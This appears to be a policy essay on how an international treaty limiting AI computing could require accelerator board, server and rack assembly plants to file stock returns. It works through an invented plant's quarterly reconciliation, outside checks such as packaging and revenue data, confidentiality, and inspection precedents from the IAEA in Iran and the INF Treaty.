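An accelerator almost always has to be mounted before anyone can run it, because the packaged chip has thousands of tiny contacts and needs hundreds of watts or more. The exceptions mostly involve unusual carriers. Cerebras, for example, sells a wafer-sized processor in a purpose-built housing, which "equivalent carriers" should cover. Finding a plant that solders accelerators to boards is also nearly sufficient evidence that somebody intends to run them, since the plant has little other reason to do it. It doesn't reveal what they will compute, because the same board can be used for a weather forecast, a chatbot or a forbidden training run.

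Declaring server assembly works almost as well, but a determined team could wire accelerator boards together on an open bench without building anything that looks like a server. The boards would need power, cooling and a link to storage, and a GB300 board already has its own CPU. The definition covers this setup if it can run software, though inspectors would have trouble recognising it from outside.

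Rack integration fails the first half of the test because two eight-GPU servers connected by ordinary network cables are already a working cluster. Owners trained many large models on such servers before the 72-GPU rack existed. However, a rack is strong evidence that its buyer plans to do a lot of AI computing, because hardly anyone spends millions of dollars on one otherwise.

Repair is unnecessary for a new cluster but becomes more important as the hardware ages. A state cut off from new accelerators could keep an old fleet running for years with a good repair shop. The nuclear negotiators dropped maintenance, but Mayhew notes that Annex I need not be limited to manufacturing, and that its purpose is to identify chokepoints in the fuel cycle. The case for including repair is stronger for servers than for centrifuges, because a repair shop can break the link between the serial numbers of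 an accelerator and its board. A shop could also return salvaged accelerators to use after their owner had reported them as scrap.

Metalwork and cabling are weak evidence of AI server assembly, because a case, a power supply or a bundle of network cable looks the same whether the server will hold accelerators or run ordinary business software. The copper backplane of an NVL72 rack is more specific to AI servers, but many AI servers don't have one. Cold plates fall between these in specificity. These items would be reasonable candidates for voluntary reporting, like Ruritania's beryllium, and a supplier's sales of backplanes might help an analyst estimate how many racks exist.

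### One stage or all of them

The argument for declaring only boards is simplicity. Each accelerator has only one first mounting, so the returns under entry (i) add up to the number of accelerators that entered use. Fewer firms would also have to file returns, since far fewer can solder a large accelerator than can put a finished card in a case.

If a government instead added up all three production entries, it would count each accelerator three times. For 100 GB300 racks, the board plant reports 3,600 boards, the tray plant 1,800 trays and the rack plant 100 racks. The three sets of products contain the same 7,200 accelerators, but the sum would be 21,600. Only entry (i) should therefore count toward the world total, and the other two entries can be compared with it.

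Those comparisons are the best reason for having more than one entry. If a board plant hides 5,000 accelerators and nobody else declares anything, no other return will contradict its own. With entry (ii) in place, a server plant that receives those accelerators must either report 5,000 that no board plant declared or file a false return too. When the two plants belong to different companies in different countries, the companies would have to collude. The check is weaker when one company owns both plants, and weaker still when both are in a country that wants to cheat.

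Entry (ii) costs more because it includes so many small firms. Letting these firms file a one-page return once a year would be safer than exempting them. If firms that handle fewer than, say, 1,000 accelerators a year were exempt, a hundred firms just under that line could together build servers with almost 100,000 accelerators.

Declaring rack integration adds the least information, because two earlier returns should already include the accelerators before the trays reach a rack plant. It should still be declared, because the rack plant usually knows which data centre the system is going to, and a firm that buys finished trays may not be covered by any other entry on the list. The rack plant need only report the number of racks and the accelerators in them. Repair shops could similarly report only the number of boards they repair and accelerators they move.

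AI work is easier to tell from ordinary work at some stages of assembly than at others. A plant that solders boards can identify the AI boards from its bill of materials, because the accelerator is a distinctive and very expensive part. A tray or rack plant can sort its orders the same way. A metal shop often can't, because its customer may not have told it what the cases are for, which is another reason to leave cases off the list.

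### Shared lines and subcontractors

A soldering line can make accelerator boards in the morning and ordinary motherboards in the afternoon. The plant should declare only the accelerator boards. The line's capacity to make them is harder to state, because it depends on how the manager divides the day. The simplest rule is to declare how many accelerator boards the line could make if it made nothing else, along with the share of its hours that it spent on them.

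A hypothetical assembly line that could finish 2,000 accelerator boards in a week, and spent 40 per cent of its hours on them, should have made at most 800. If it declared 1,200, at least one of the figures for capacity, hours or output would be wrong. Ruritania's graphite maker set a precedent by declaring its whole capacity even though nearly all its customers were non-nuclear.

If an ODM sends some of its soldering to an outside shop, the shop should file, because the duty to declare falls on the site where the work is done. The ODM should also list its subcontractors so that officials can spot any shop that has not filed.

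The nuclear system's rules on research, which are separate from its rules on manufacturing, are a useful model for this. When several organisations share a project, the IAEA's guidelines for research declarations call for a separate entry for each organisation and place, including places in other states, and a description of who does what. A server treaty could require the same for contracted assembly. Each government would still report the plants on its own territory and would also name the foreign shops that its companies use.

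### Prototypes and racks that cloud companies build

Chip designers and ODMs build small batches of boards before mass production to find design flaws. Firms guard these prototypes closely and will ask for an exemption. A blanket exemption for research would be easy to abuse. The American tariff defines research and development to include any "systematic, intensive study directed toward greater knowledge", and much of what an AI company does with a cluster could fit that definition.

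Prototypes should be declared if the accelerators on them work. Nuclear declarations also cover development work. For example, the IAEA's sample research declaration for Ruritania includes a university's prototype oven for making reactor fuel. To protect a new product, a firm could report the number of accelerators under a code name and leave out the design. Boards with dummy packages, which engineers use to test heat and soldering, contain no accelerators and need not be declared.

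Some cloud companies buy trays and fill the racks themselves. If they do it in a workshop and then ship the racks to a data centre, the workshop is an assembler and should file under entry (iii). If technicians fill the racks in the hall where they will run, a second return would add little, because MIRI's draft would already oblige the state to register the chips in that hall. The treaty could accept the data-centre register in place of a return under entry (iii), provided the register gives the trays' serial numbers.

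The exemption should stop there. A cloud company that fits accelerator boards into cases on its own premises is assembling servers under entry (ii), even if it never sells one. Otherwise the largest buyers, which have the most money and engineers, could avoid declaring a whole stage of production by doing it themselves.

### Idle and convertible lines

The nuclear rule does not require a state to declare a workshop that could make a listed item but doesn't. The same rule for servers would exclude many factories, because almost any modern soldering line could, with preparation, make accelerator boards. A list of all such lines would cover much of the world's electronics industry, including factories that make washing-machine controllers, and no agency could use it.

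A middle course is to look for equipment that has only one use. Mayhew discusses the Non-Proliferation Treaty's phrase "especially designed or prepared", which Annex II uses to separate nuclear equipment from similar ordinary goods. Annex II lists reactor pressure vessels but not other metal vessels. Board plants have equipment of this kind, because powering up and testing a particular accelerator board requires fixtures that match its connectors and software that recognises its chips.

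A plant that holds test fixtures for accelerator boards should declare under entry (i) even if its assembly line was idle all year. It would report its capacity and an output of zero. It could leave the list only after scrapping the fixtures or reporting where they went. This is stricter than the nuclear practice of one last entry because a soldering line with its fixtures on a shelf takes far less time to restart than a centrifuge workshop.

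The same approach works less well for servers, because neither Vera Rubin trays nor eight-GPU servers need much special equipment. For entry (ii), the treaty could require a plant to keep filing declarations for two years after it assembles its last server. That would show inspectors where experienced workers and spare floor space are, but it would not reveal a workshop that had never built an AI server.

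## Completing and checking a plant's return

The four draft entries determine which plants must file. Whether anyone can notice a missing accelerator depends on what those plants report. An official should be able to take the number of accelerators a plant held on the first day of the quarter, add those that came in, subtract those that went out, and get the number on the shelves. This check, called count reconciliation, is ordinary bookkeeping, but the nuclear forms have no fields for applying it to equipment.

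### The fields of a return

The table below sets out a possible return beside the nearest equivalents in the American *Report Handbook for Sites of IAEA-Selected Facilities*.

| Field | What the plant enters | Equivalent on the US nuclear forms |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Name, owner, address, coordinates, contacts for inspectors | Yes, on a separate site form |
| Building | Building and rooms, as marked on a site map | Yes |
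| Activity | Draft entry (i), (ii), (iii) or (iv) | Yes, as a code from 1 to 15 |
| Accelerator model | Maker's part number, and the packages in each board, tray or rack | None |
| Capacity | Units a month if the line made nothing else, and the share of hours used | None for manufacturing |
| Output | Exact number of units, and of accelerators in them | Approximate annual production |
| Stock | Accelerators on site at the start and end, whoever owns them | None for equipment |
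| Sources | Each supplying plant, with quantities and shipment numbers | Imports only, when the IAEA asks about one |
| Destinations | Each receiving plant or data centre, with the same details | Exports only, on a separate quarterly form |

A drafter could copy the site and building fields from the American site form with few changes. That form already includes coordinates, a 24-hour telephone number, and a named person for inspectors to call, with at least one deputy.

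The main additions are stock, sources and destinations, because the figures can't balance without them. The nuclear forms include stock for some materials, such as the amount held on 31 December at a site with a tonne or more of impure uranium or thorium, but they have no similar box for finished rotor tubes. The stock field for servers should include accelerators on the test floor, on loan to engineers or waiting for repair, and the destinations field should include faulty units returned to a supplier.

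The destinations in a return also help with tracking chips after they leave the plant. Scher and Thiergart suggest locating AI chips at a single point in time, for instance through states' own reports and physical inspections, and keeping them under observation from then on. For a new accelerator, a convenient time is the day its rack leaves the factory. If the return names the data centre receiving the rack, the host country's government can be asked whether it arrived.

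The company official who certifies the American forms signs for a whole site, and a separate contact person, who need not have filled in the forms, answers questions about them. A server return needs a signatory closer to the goods, because someone at head office could honestly certify, to the best of their knowledge, a figure they had never had a chance to check. The manager in charge of the plant's stores should therefore sign for the count, and a director should sign for everything else.

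An outside auditor could also test a sample of returns each year, with particular attention to consigned accelerators, which the assembler's ordinary audit may not cover.

A server plant should enter its figures in every return, even if they are all zero. The nuclear forms let a company whose activity has not changed tick a box saying so and leave the rest blank, including the production figure. That option saves work when the purpose is to know that a workshop still exists, but the server form would have to omit it.

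### From the plant to the international body

The deadlines for a plant's return could follow those for American exports of listed nuclear equipment. The exporter must report within 15 days of the end of the quarter, and the state must send its export declaration to the IAEA within 60 days of the end of the quarter. On the same schedule, a server plant would file its January to March return by 15 April, and its government would have until 30 May to pass the figures on.

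The national authority would do most of the checking in those 45 days. It would confirm that each return balances, match shipments between plants in its own country, and ask companies about any differences. American sites have 15 working days to answer a request for more information, which seems long enough for a factory with computerised stock records.

The international body would then match shipments that crossed a border. The IAEA's numbered entries already allow this, because an entry can refer to one that another state filed. The agency uses these references when it asks an importing state to confirm an export, and an American importer then has 30 working days to reply. A server treaty should make the matching routine, with both plants quoting the same shipment number. If the body checked only on request, it would first need a reason to be suspicious.

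Returns would also have to be electronic. The IAEA accepts paper, though it has written software for states to use, and it encourages them to file early so that its staff do not receive too much data at once on 15 May. A server system would create the same problem four times a year, with far more data each time.

Governments might change a plant's figures before passing them on. To guard against this, the plant could send the international body a digital fingerprint of its return on the day it files. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file. It reveals nothing useful about the contents, but any later change to the file produces a different code. If inspectors later obtained the plant's original, they could tell whether the government had altered the return. This wouldn't help if the government had told the plant what to write.

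### One invented plant, one quarter

Palo Bajo Racks is an invented company in Ruritania, the country that the IAEA made up for its sample declarations. It buys finished GB300 compute trays, each with four GPUs, and builds them into racks of 72 GPUs, so it files under draft entry (iii). Its first-quarter figures are also invented.

| | GPUs | Trays |
|---|---|---|
| Stock on 1 January | 3,000 | 750 |
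| Received from the tray plant | + 110,000 | + 27,500 |
| Shipped in 1,500 racks | − 108,000 | − 27,000 |
| Returned as faulty | − 1,600 | − 400 |
| **Stock on 31 March, by the books** | **3,400** | **850** |
| **Stock on 31 March, by count** | **2,400** | **600** |
| Missing | 1,000 | 250 |

On 31 March an official from the national authority watches the stores staff count 240 trays on the shelves and 20 racks on test. Each rack holds 18 trays, so the total is 600. The books list 850.

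The missing 1,000 GPUs are 0.9 per cent of what the plant received, or about 14 racks. Epoch AI's notes to its estimates of AI chip sales list reported prices of $3 million to $4 million for a GB300 rack, so the loss is worth roughly $40 million to $55 million.

A gap of 1,000 GPUs is exactly 250 trays. It doesn't match a forgotten shipment of racks, because fourteen racks would hold 1,008 GPUs. A clerk may have entered a delivery of 250 trays twice, or recorded it when it left the supplier, before it arrived. The plant may have sent back 650 faulty trays with paperwork for 400. Someone may also have stolen 250 trays.

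The tray plant's return helps distinguish between these explanations. If the plant shipped only 27,250 trays, the clerk probably made a mistake. If it received 650 faulty ones, the paperwork was wrong. But if its figures agree with those of Palo Bajo Racks, and the customers confirm that they received 1,500 racks, the trays disappeared at the rack plant.

Serial numbers would identify the missing trays. Without serial numbers, the authority knows only how many trays to look for. The plant scans each tray when it arrives and when it leaves, so striking from the arrival list every tray that has left or is still in stock leaves 250 serial numbers. The authority can send these to repair shops, other assemblers and data centres.

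A dishonest manager would try to make the plant's records match its stock. Reporting 2,600 faulty GPUs returned instead of 1,600 would do this, but the figure would not match the tray plant's return. Reporting 1,000 GPUs as scrap would be safer for the manager, because no other company would have a record to check against. Plants should therefore keep scrapped accelerators until an official has seen them.

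If Ruritania rounded large numbers to two significant figures, as on the American nuclear form, the plant would report its shipments of 108,000 GPUs as 110,000, an error of 2,000, or twice the loss. The other GPU figures in the table would not change, because they already have only two significant figures. The books would then show a closing stock of 1,400, and the count of 2,400 would look like a surplus of 1,000.

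This rule rounds any shipment figure from 105,000 to just under 115,000 GPUs to 110,000, a range of 10,000 GPUs, or nearly 139 racks. Reporting in racks would have avoided the problem here, but only because 1,500 is already a round number. A plant that shipped 1,549 racks would also report 1,500, leaving out 3,528 GPUs.

### How exact, and how often

The rounding suits the purpose of Annex I. The IAEA says manufacturing declarations give it "an overview of the infrastructure directly supporting the State's nuclear fuel cycle". The agency compares the scope and scale of the workshops with the state's declared programme, looking for places that could support undeclared work. Whether a country makes centrifuges at all is very important to that comparison, but a difference between 148 and 150 in one workshop's output hardly affects it.

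A limit on computing depends on the number of chips. The draft treaty by MIRI's researchers bans training runs at 10^24 operations. At the speed they assume for an H100, 1,000 of these chips would reach that level in about 12 days. The GPUs in a GB300 rack are faster. Real clusters lose some time to communication, but less than 1 per cent of one plant's quarterly output, if it went missing, could still be enough for a forbidden run.

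Losses also add up across plants. Scher and Thiergart warn that distributed training could let several sites, each with perhaps 5,000 chips, do a large run together. In late 2025 Morgan Stanley expected manufacturers to ship 70,000 to 80,000 GB200 and GB300 racks in 2026, according to Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA GB200/300 NVL72 rack monthly shipment statistics, expected to triple next year?* (2025). At 72 GPUs per rack, one per cent of 75,000 racks is 54,000 GPUs. A tolerance set as a percentage would therefore allow larger losses as the industry grew.

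The treaty should set the tolerance as a fixed number instead. Inspectors of nuclear plants have to accept small gaps because they measure powders and liquids with imperfect instruments. Trays are separate, numbered objects, so any gap is a clerical mistake or a real loss. Small mistakes will be common in a plant that handles 110,000 GPUs, and the national authority can settle most of them. A reasonable rule would be to tell the international body about any unexplained gap of more than 72 GPUs, the number in one rack.

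The frequency of returns is harder to get right. If someone stole the 250 trays on 2 January, the figures might not reach the international body until 30 May, almost five months later. This is much faster than the annual nuclear calendar but slow compared with a 12-day training run. Quarterly returns could reveal the theft and prompt a search, but they could not prevent the run.

Large assemblers could report faster. Taiwan-listed companies publish their revenue every month, and Foxconn's October figure was out by 5 November (Tu 2026, *Foxconn October revenue tops NT$1.3T on consumer and AI demand*). A company that can total its worldwide sales that quickly should be able to count its accelerators within ten days of the month's end. Plants that handle more than, say, 10,000 accelerators a month could file monthly, with a physical count every quarter. Smaller plants could file quarterly, and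 the smallest once a year.

The date of the count needs some thought, because the end of a quarter can be the busiest time. Brown's figures for the first quarter of 2026 show that Quanta took in 45 per cent of its revenue in March, Inventec 44 per cent, Wistron 39 per cent and Foxconn 38 per cent. The Lunar New Year holiday, which shortens February, is probably part of the reason, but the figures still mean that trucks were leaving faster than usual when a quarterly count would take place.

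The authority could choose a date in the middle of a month and give the plants a few days' notice. A company's plants should all count on the same day. Otherwise one that was 250 trays short could borrow them from another, and the official would count the same trays twice.

### One GPU in three returns

An accelerator can pass through several companies before it becomes part of a server. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, during early production of the H100, Nvidia collected finished chips from TSMC and consigned them to Foxconn, which mounted each on a small module. The modules went on consignment to Wistron, which fitted eight of them and four switch chips to a larger board and tested it. Nvidia then sold the boards to server makers. Foxconn, Wistron and the server maker would each truthfully include the same H100 in a return.

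Counting only first mountings toward the world total, as the draft entries would, avoids adding it up three times. The balance offers another method, which also uses the information from the later plants. Suppose that Palo Bajo's tray supplier gets its boards from a third invented plant. Their returns for the quarter would look like this before anyone counts the stock:

| Plant | Received | Shipped onward | Sent back | Change in stock |
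|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board plant | 112,000 from packagers | 110,400 | 0 | + 1,600 |
| Tray plant | 110,400, plus 1,600 sent back | 110,000 | 0 | + 2,000 |
| Rack plant | 110,000 | 108,000 to data centres | 1,600 | + 400 |

Adding up what the plants shipped onward gives 328,400 GPUs, nearly three times the real number. Every shipment between two of these plants appears once as goods out and once as goods in, so these entries cancel. For the whole chain, the accelerators received from packagers therefore equal those delivered to data centres, plus the increase in stock, plus scrap. Here, the plants received 112,000 accelerators from packagers, delivered 108,000 to data centres, added 4,000 to stock and scrapped none.

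The count at the rack plant shows its stock down by 600 instead of up by 400. The chain's stock increase falls to 3,000, so only 111,000 of the 112,000 GPUs are accounted for. The equation gives the size of the loss, and the separate balances show that it happened at the rack plant.

The cancellation works only if the international body can confirm that the 110,000 GPUs leaving one plant are the ones arriving at the next. It can do this through cross-references if both returns include the shipment numbers. Goods still in transit at the end of the quarter go on a separate line, and the receiving plant clears them in its next return.

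Serial numbers would allow a more thorough check. A computer could merge the lists from all three plants and count a GPU that appeared three times only once. It would also detect whether a plant had replaced missing GPUs with older ones to reach the right total. The files would be small, since 110,000 serial numbers of 20 characters each take up about 2 megabytes.

A rack plant that buys its trays would need the tray plant to supply the list linking each tray to its four GPUs.

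Cross-references are the better starting point, because companies already number their delivery notes. A treaty could require plants to keep serial numbers and provide them when a balance fails. It could later require plants to submit them routinely, once the international body had shown that it could protect the data.

### Packaging output

The companies that file returns all have a stake in what they report, so a verifier would want figures from outside those companies. Chip packagers are the obvious source, because every accelerator the board plant receives has to leave a packaging plant first.

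The closest thing to a published reconciliation is Epoch AI's dataset on chip components, which covers 2024 and 2025. It compares the wafers, packaging and memory used in Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon accelerators with the world's supply of each. Epoch starts with estimated sales in each quarter. Because packaging begins about eight weeks before the sale, it assigns two-thirds of the packaging to the previous quarter. It then adds chips that the companies had made but not sold, and calculates how much packaging capacity the total would have used.

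The answer for 2025 was about 87 per cent of TSMC's capacity for CoWoS, the packaging method that nearly all high-end accelerators use. This is plausible but too coarse to reveal a loss of 1,000 GPUs. TSMC does not publish its capacity, and the industry reports that Epoch relies on give figures from 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month for the end of 2025. Epoch also warns that an annual total is more reliable than a surprising figure for a single quarter.

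Unsold chips account for the largest difference between packaging output and server output. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025. Earlier that year, American export rules had left it with 600,000 to 700,000 H20s, a weaker chip made for China, that it could not sell. A verifier who compared the two outputs would have found more than a million accelerators missing, when many were in warehouses. The four draft entries don't cover a warehouse that holds packaged accelerators but mounts none of them, so the chip designer or the packager would have to declare that stock.

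### Comparing chips with racks

Epoch's comparison stops at the chip package, and no published estimate appears to extend it to servers and racks. A rough attempt to do so shows that the public figures are far apart.

KGI (2025) forecast that Wistron, Quanta and Foxconn would ship 27,000 to 28,000 GB200 and GB300 racks in 2025. Morgan Stanley's December estimate, reported by Wallstreetcn, was 27,300, including about 5,500 in November. Even with no output in December, that leaves at most 21,800 racks for the first ten months, which would hold 1.57 million GPUs at 72 each.

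Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had shipped 3 million GPUs of the Blackwell generation, which these racks contain, by October 2025. He gave the figure as 6 million because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each package separately. About 1.4 million Blackwell GPUs were therefore outside the finished racks that the analysts counted. Some were in eight-GPU servers, and some were in boards and trays that factories had not yet put into racks. Others may have been in racks that the analysts did not include. These figures are hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's view that the 72-GPU rack is by far the most popular form of Blackwell, unless a great many GPUs were waiting in factories.

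Nobody outside the companies can say how the 1.4 million are divided. Returns with stock and output figures would show this directly, because board plants would report what they had mounted and each later plant would report what it still held.

Estimates of the number of chips sold are no more exact. Epoch's model, which divides Nvidia's revenue by estimated prices, gave 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs for the period in which Huang claimed 3 million, and 4.3 million of the previous generation, against Huang's 4 million. Epoch calls these results "not far off", which is fair for estimating how much computing the world has. But its Blackwell figure is 460,000 GPUs below Huang's, a gap 460 times the loss at Palo Bajo Racks.

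If a treaty required packagers to file their own returns, verifiers would not need such estimates. The board plant's 112,000 GPUs should match the packagers' shipments to that address. Verifiers would have to compare individual shipments, because a packager's quarterly total and an assembler's cover different chips.

### Customs statistics and company revenue

Customs statistics are a weak check because their most useful figure is the value of exports, and converting that into racks requires assuming a price. If Ruritania's exports of servers were worth $5 billion, the number of racks could be 1,250 at $4 million each or 1,667 at $3 million, a difference of about 30,000 GPUs. Individual customs entries are more useful because each has a date, an exporter and a recipient. A national authority with access to them could check that every foreign shipment on a plant's return had crossed the border.

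The large Taiwanese assemblers all publish monthly revenue quickly, but it is a limited outside check on a plant's return because it covers everything a company sells. Foxconn's cloud and networking division, which includes AI servers, supplied 54 per cent of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Observer's *Foxconn Chairman Young Liu Wants to Build Half the World’s A.I. Servers* (2026). Most of the rest comes from phones, computers and components.

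In October, Foxconn's revenue rose 12.7 per cent from the month before, to NT$1.3 trillion ($39.8 billion). Tu reports strong growth in consumer products, computers and components, and attributes the rise partly to higher prices, so it may not mean that Foxconn built more racks.

Consignment makes revenue even more misleading. At the invented prices used earlier, a rack brings in $4 million if the assembler buys and resells the accelerators and $1 million if the customer supplies them. If Palo Bajo Racks bought all its trays, its 1,500 racks would bring in $6 billion. If it switched half its orders to consignment, the same racks would bring in $3.75 billion. An outsider who still divided by $4 million would estimate 938 racks and suspect that more than 40,000 GPUs were missing.

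Foxconn has a reason to switch to consignment. According to DIGITIMES, it told investors that consignment is better for gross margins than buying and reselling. Longport, an investment site, reported that Quanta expected some of its projects to move to consignment in the second half of 2026.

Revenue and shipments can already change at very different rates. In May 2026 Foxconn expected its AI server shipments to more than double during the year, according to DIGITIMES's *Foxconn says AI server mix and consignment model will drive annual shipments* (2026). Its total revenue grew 30 per cent in the first quarter and 46 per cent in the third. A verifier could still use revenue as a sign that something had changed at a company, but could not get from it a number to compare with a return.

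A check is also less independent when the plant and its customer belong to the same group. For example, Foxconn's subsidiary Visionbay.ai announced a cluster of Nvidia servers in October 2026. If a Foxconn plant supplied that cluster, one group would control both the shipping record and the receipt. Inspectors should pay more attention to sales within a group than to sales between unrelated companies.

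### What a return gives away

Exact figures for each customer would be valuable to competitors, because a list of destinations shows how much computing an AI developer is about to have, often months before the developer can use it. Foxconn and OpenAI agreed in November 2025 to design server hardware together. According to Observer, the agreement gave OpenAI an option to buy the systems but no obligation. A return that listed racks bound for an OpenAI site would reveal that OpenAI had used the option, perhaps before either company wanted to announce it.

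Assemblers would also worry about each other. KGI estimated that Wistron shipped 40 per cent of the three Taiwanese firms' GB200 and GB300 racks in the second quarter of 2025, and forecast that its share would fall to 19 per cent by the fourth, while Foxconn's rose from 30 to 54 per cent. Returns would replace these estimates with actual figures, and a cloud company that saw them would know which supplier was short of work and might accept a lower price.

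Some of this information could also move share prices. Foxconn's shares rose by nearly 10 per cent, the daily limit, on 24 November 2026 after Huang returned as Nvidia's chief executive. An official who saw a fall in Foxconn's shipments before investors did could profit from it, so the authorities would need rules against trading on information in the returns. Governments would also worry about disclosing destinations such as military data centres and intelligence agencies.

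The IAEA's protections for confidential information provide a starting point. Article 15 of the Additional Protocol requires the agency to maintain a "stringent regime", with rules for handling the information, conditions in staff contracts, and procedures for dealing with leaks. The Board of Governors reviews these arrangements periodically. But a typical manufacturing entry in a nuclear declaration contains a rounded figure and an address, which few competitors would pay for, so a server return would need stronger protection.

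The simplest way to protect a plant's confidential data is to send less of it. A plant could give its national authority the full return, while the international body received only the accelerator totals, the stock figures and a code for each shipment. The sender and the recipient would each make the code by combining the shipment number and the quantity with a secret key printed on the delivery note. Matching codes would show that the two plants agreed, without revealing the quantity or the customer. If a code had no match, the body would ask both governments for the details of that shipment. Without the key, anyone could work out the shipment number and quantity by trying the possibilities, because shipment numbers follow patterns and quantities are small.

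Under this arrangement, the body could not add up the hidden shipments to check the declared total, so inspectors would have to do that at the plant from the full records. Two plants that agreed on a false quantity would also produce matching codes, and it would take a physical count to show that their stock did not balance.

If a country has only one server plant, publishing the national total reveals that plant's output. Statistical offices commonly withhold figures that cover too few companies, and the international body could do the same by publishing only world or regional totals, a quarter or two late. Member governments would want more detail because they would be relying on the result. They could be told which balances had failed and by how many accelerators, without the customers' names.

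## Inspecting plants: lessons from centrifuge workshops and missile factories

The gap of 250 trays at Palo Bajo Racks was found because an official of the national authority watched the staff count the stock. A rival government would be unlikely to trust that official's word, so an international body would have to send its own people. Two earlier agreements kept cameras or inspectors at factories for years. Under the Iran nuclear deal of 2015, the IAEA monitored the workshops that made centrifuge parts. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, American and Soviet inspectors watched the gates of each other's missile plants.

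### Iran's rotor tubes

Iran concluded a nuclear deal in July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain and the United States, and the IAEA began to verify it on 16 January 2016. One section covered the manufacture of centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows, the flexible joints that connect lengths of tube. Iran gave the agency an inventory of every tube and bellows it had, including those inside finished centrifuges, and then reported changes. Inspectors could count and number the parts. Iran also declared the workshops and machines that made them, and the agency monitored these continuously, partly with cameras and seals. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the aim was to verify that the machines made tubes and bellows only for activities the deal allowed.

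Annex I would have required the same workshops to report only a rough figure once a year. With an opening inventory and a constant watch on the machines, inspectors could check that every rotor tube was in a centrifuge, in a store or among the rejects. The quarterly count would do the same for accelerators.

The agency put the cost of all its work in Iran under the deal and the Additional Protocol at €10.4 million a year in 2025, the price of three or four GB300 racks. Of that, €4.6 million came from voluntary contributions. The agency gave no separate figure for the workshops.

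### Losing count

Iran began to drop its commitments under the nuclear deal on 8 May 2019, exactly a year after the United States announced that it was leaving. On 23 February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and its remaining commitments. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) describes the temporary arrangement that followed. The cameras kept recording and agency staff serviced them every three months, but the recordings stayed in Iran under seal. If Iran returned to the deal, the agency would use them to reconstruct what the workshops had made.

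The plan ran into trouble within months. In June 2021, an incident that Iran blamed on sabotage damaged equipment at the Karaj workshop, and some of the data disappeared. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute*, Iran removed the four cameras there and did not let the agency install new ones until December. The agency could not rule out that the workshop had operated in the meantime.

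Seals worked better than cameras at the Karaj centrifuge workshop. In January 2022 inspectors sealed every production machine there before taking the cameras down, and production stopped (IAEA, 2022). Iran later moved machines to Natanz, where the agency switched on its cameras before removing the seals, according to another IAEA report (2022). A sealed machine cannot run unless somebody breaks the seal, so the agency did not need to watch it every day. The same method would suit an idle server plant, where inspectors could seal the test fixtures that accelerator boards need and check the seals once a year.

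In June 2022 Iran announced it would remove the equipment the agency had installed under the deal, including 27 cameras. The agency said it might still be able to check Iran's figures if the interruption lasted no more than three to four weeks. Nuclear Engineering International reports that cameras returned to rotor and bellows workshops at one location in early May 2023, nearly eleven months later. By then the agency had lost what it calls continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record that lets inspectors account for every item since their last full count. It has said it cannot restore this record for centrifuges, rotors or bellows.

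Inspectors could still visit Iran's enrichment plants until June 2025, and they knew of more than 20,000 centrifuges installed there. They did not know how many others Iran had in storage or at undeclared sites. A register of chips in data centres would have the same weakness without figures from the factories.

Israel's attacks in June 2025 destroyed two buildings at Karaj and hit workshops in Tehran and Isfahan, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again from 28 February 2026. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026), an American research group, notes that the agency recorded another strike on Karaj but did not report the condition of the known workshops. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), dated 4 June, states that the agency "cannot provide any information on Iran's current inventory of centrifuges".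 The agency also could not tell whether Iran had stopped making them.

Little had changed by late 2026. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026). A confidential agency report from 13 November said inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Neither article mentions new access to the centrifuge workshops.

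All three centrifuge workshops that Israel hit in June 2025 once had IAEA cameras. Israel may well have known the addresses from its own intelligence, but a government that must declare its factories could wrongly conclude that inspections had exposed the workshops. This concern is weaker for server plants, because most assemblers already publicise where they build.

### At the gates of Votkinsk and Magna

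The INF Treaty eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Starting a month after the treaty took effect on 1 June 1988, each side could keep up to 30 resident inspectors at one of the other's plants, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. The Americans chose the Votkinsk Machine Building Plant, near the Urals, where Soviet workers had assembled the SS-20. The Soviets chose Hercules Plant No. 1 in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II until June 1987.

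The inspectors stayed outside the production buildings. They patrolled the perimeter, watched the exits around the clock and checked what came out. In Utah they inspected every departing vehicle long enough to hold a banned missile (Lifflander, 2012, *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*).

Votkinsk was harder to inspect because it still made a long-range missile that the treaty allowed, and shipped it in a closed railcar. To tell this missile from an SS-20 without opening the car, the Americans brought CargoScan, a machine that took a radiographic image of the load as a cable pulled the railcar through. CargoScan was late, partly because it was complex and partly because the two governments had to settle exactly how to use it. The Moscow Times (2015) reports that opponents of the treaty in Washington, such as Senator Jesse Helms, cited the delay as proof that nobody could verify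 peace.

The governments agreed on procedures in December 1989. Soviet officials then raised further concerns about CargoScan, and the two sides changed how it operated. It was working by the end of March 1990, about 21 months after the inspectors could first take up their posts. A similar delay at a server plant could outlast the rack design being assembled there, since Nvidia replaces its main design roughly every year. A treaty should therefore settle what each instrument may record before inspections begin.

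Reciprocity helped keep the arrangement going. Soviet officials at Votkinsk often brought up how the Americans were treating Soviet inspectors in Utah, and the American site commanders flew to Magna to see for themselves. According to DTRA, the US defence agency responsible for the inspections, monitoring at both plants ended on 31 May 2001. At each gate, a full team of thirty working for nearly thirteen years would amount to almost 390 person-years.

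START I kept American monitors at Votkinsk, but their job changed to counting the missiles that left, because the treaty limited the number of long-range missiles instead of banning a whole class. New START, which took effect in 2011, replaced the resident monitors with a requirement that each side give the other 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory. Every missile had a unique identifier, which inspectors could later read at a base. This combination of a shipping notice, a serial number and a later spot check is the closest military precedent for a server return. Russia stopped sending the notices in 2023, after suspending its participation, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

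### Why a server plant is harder to watch

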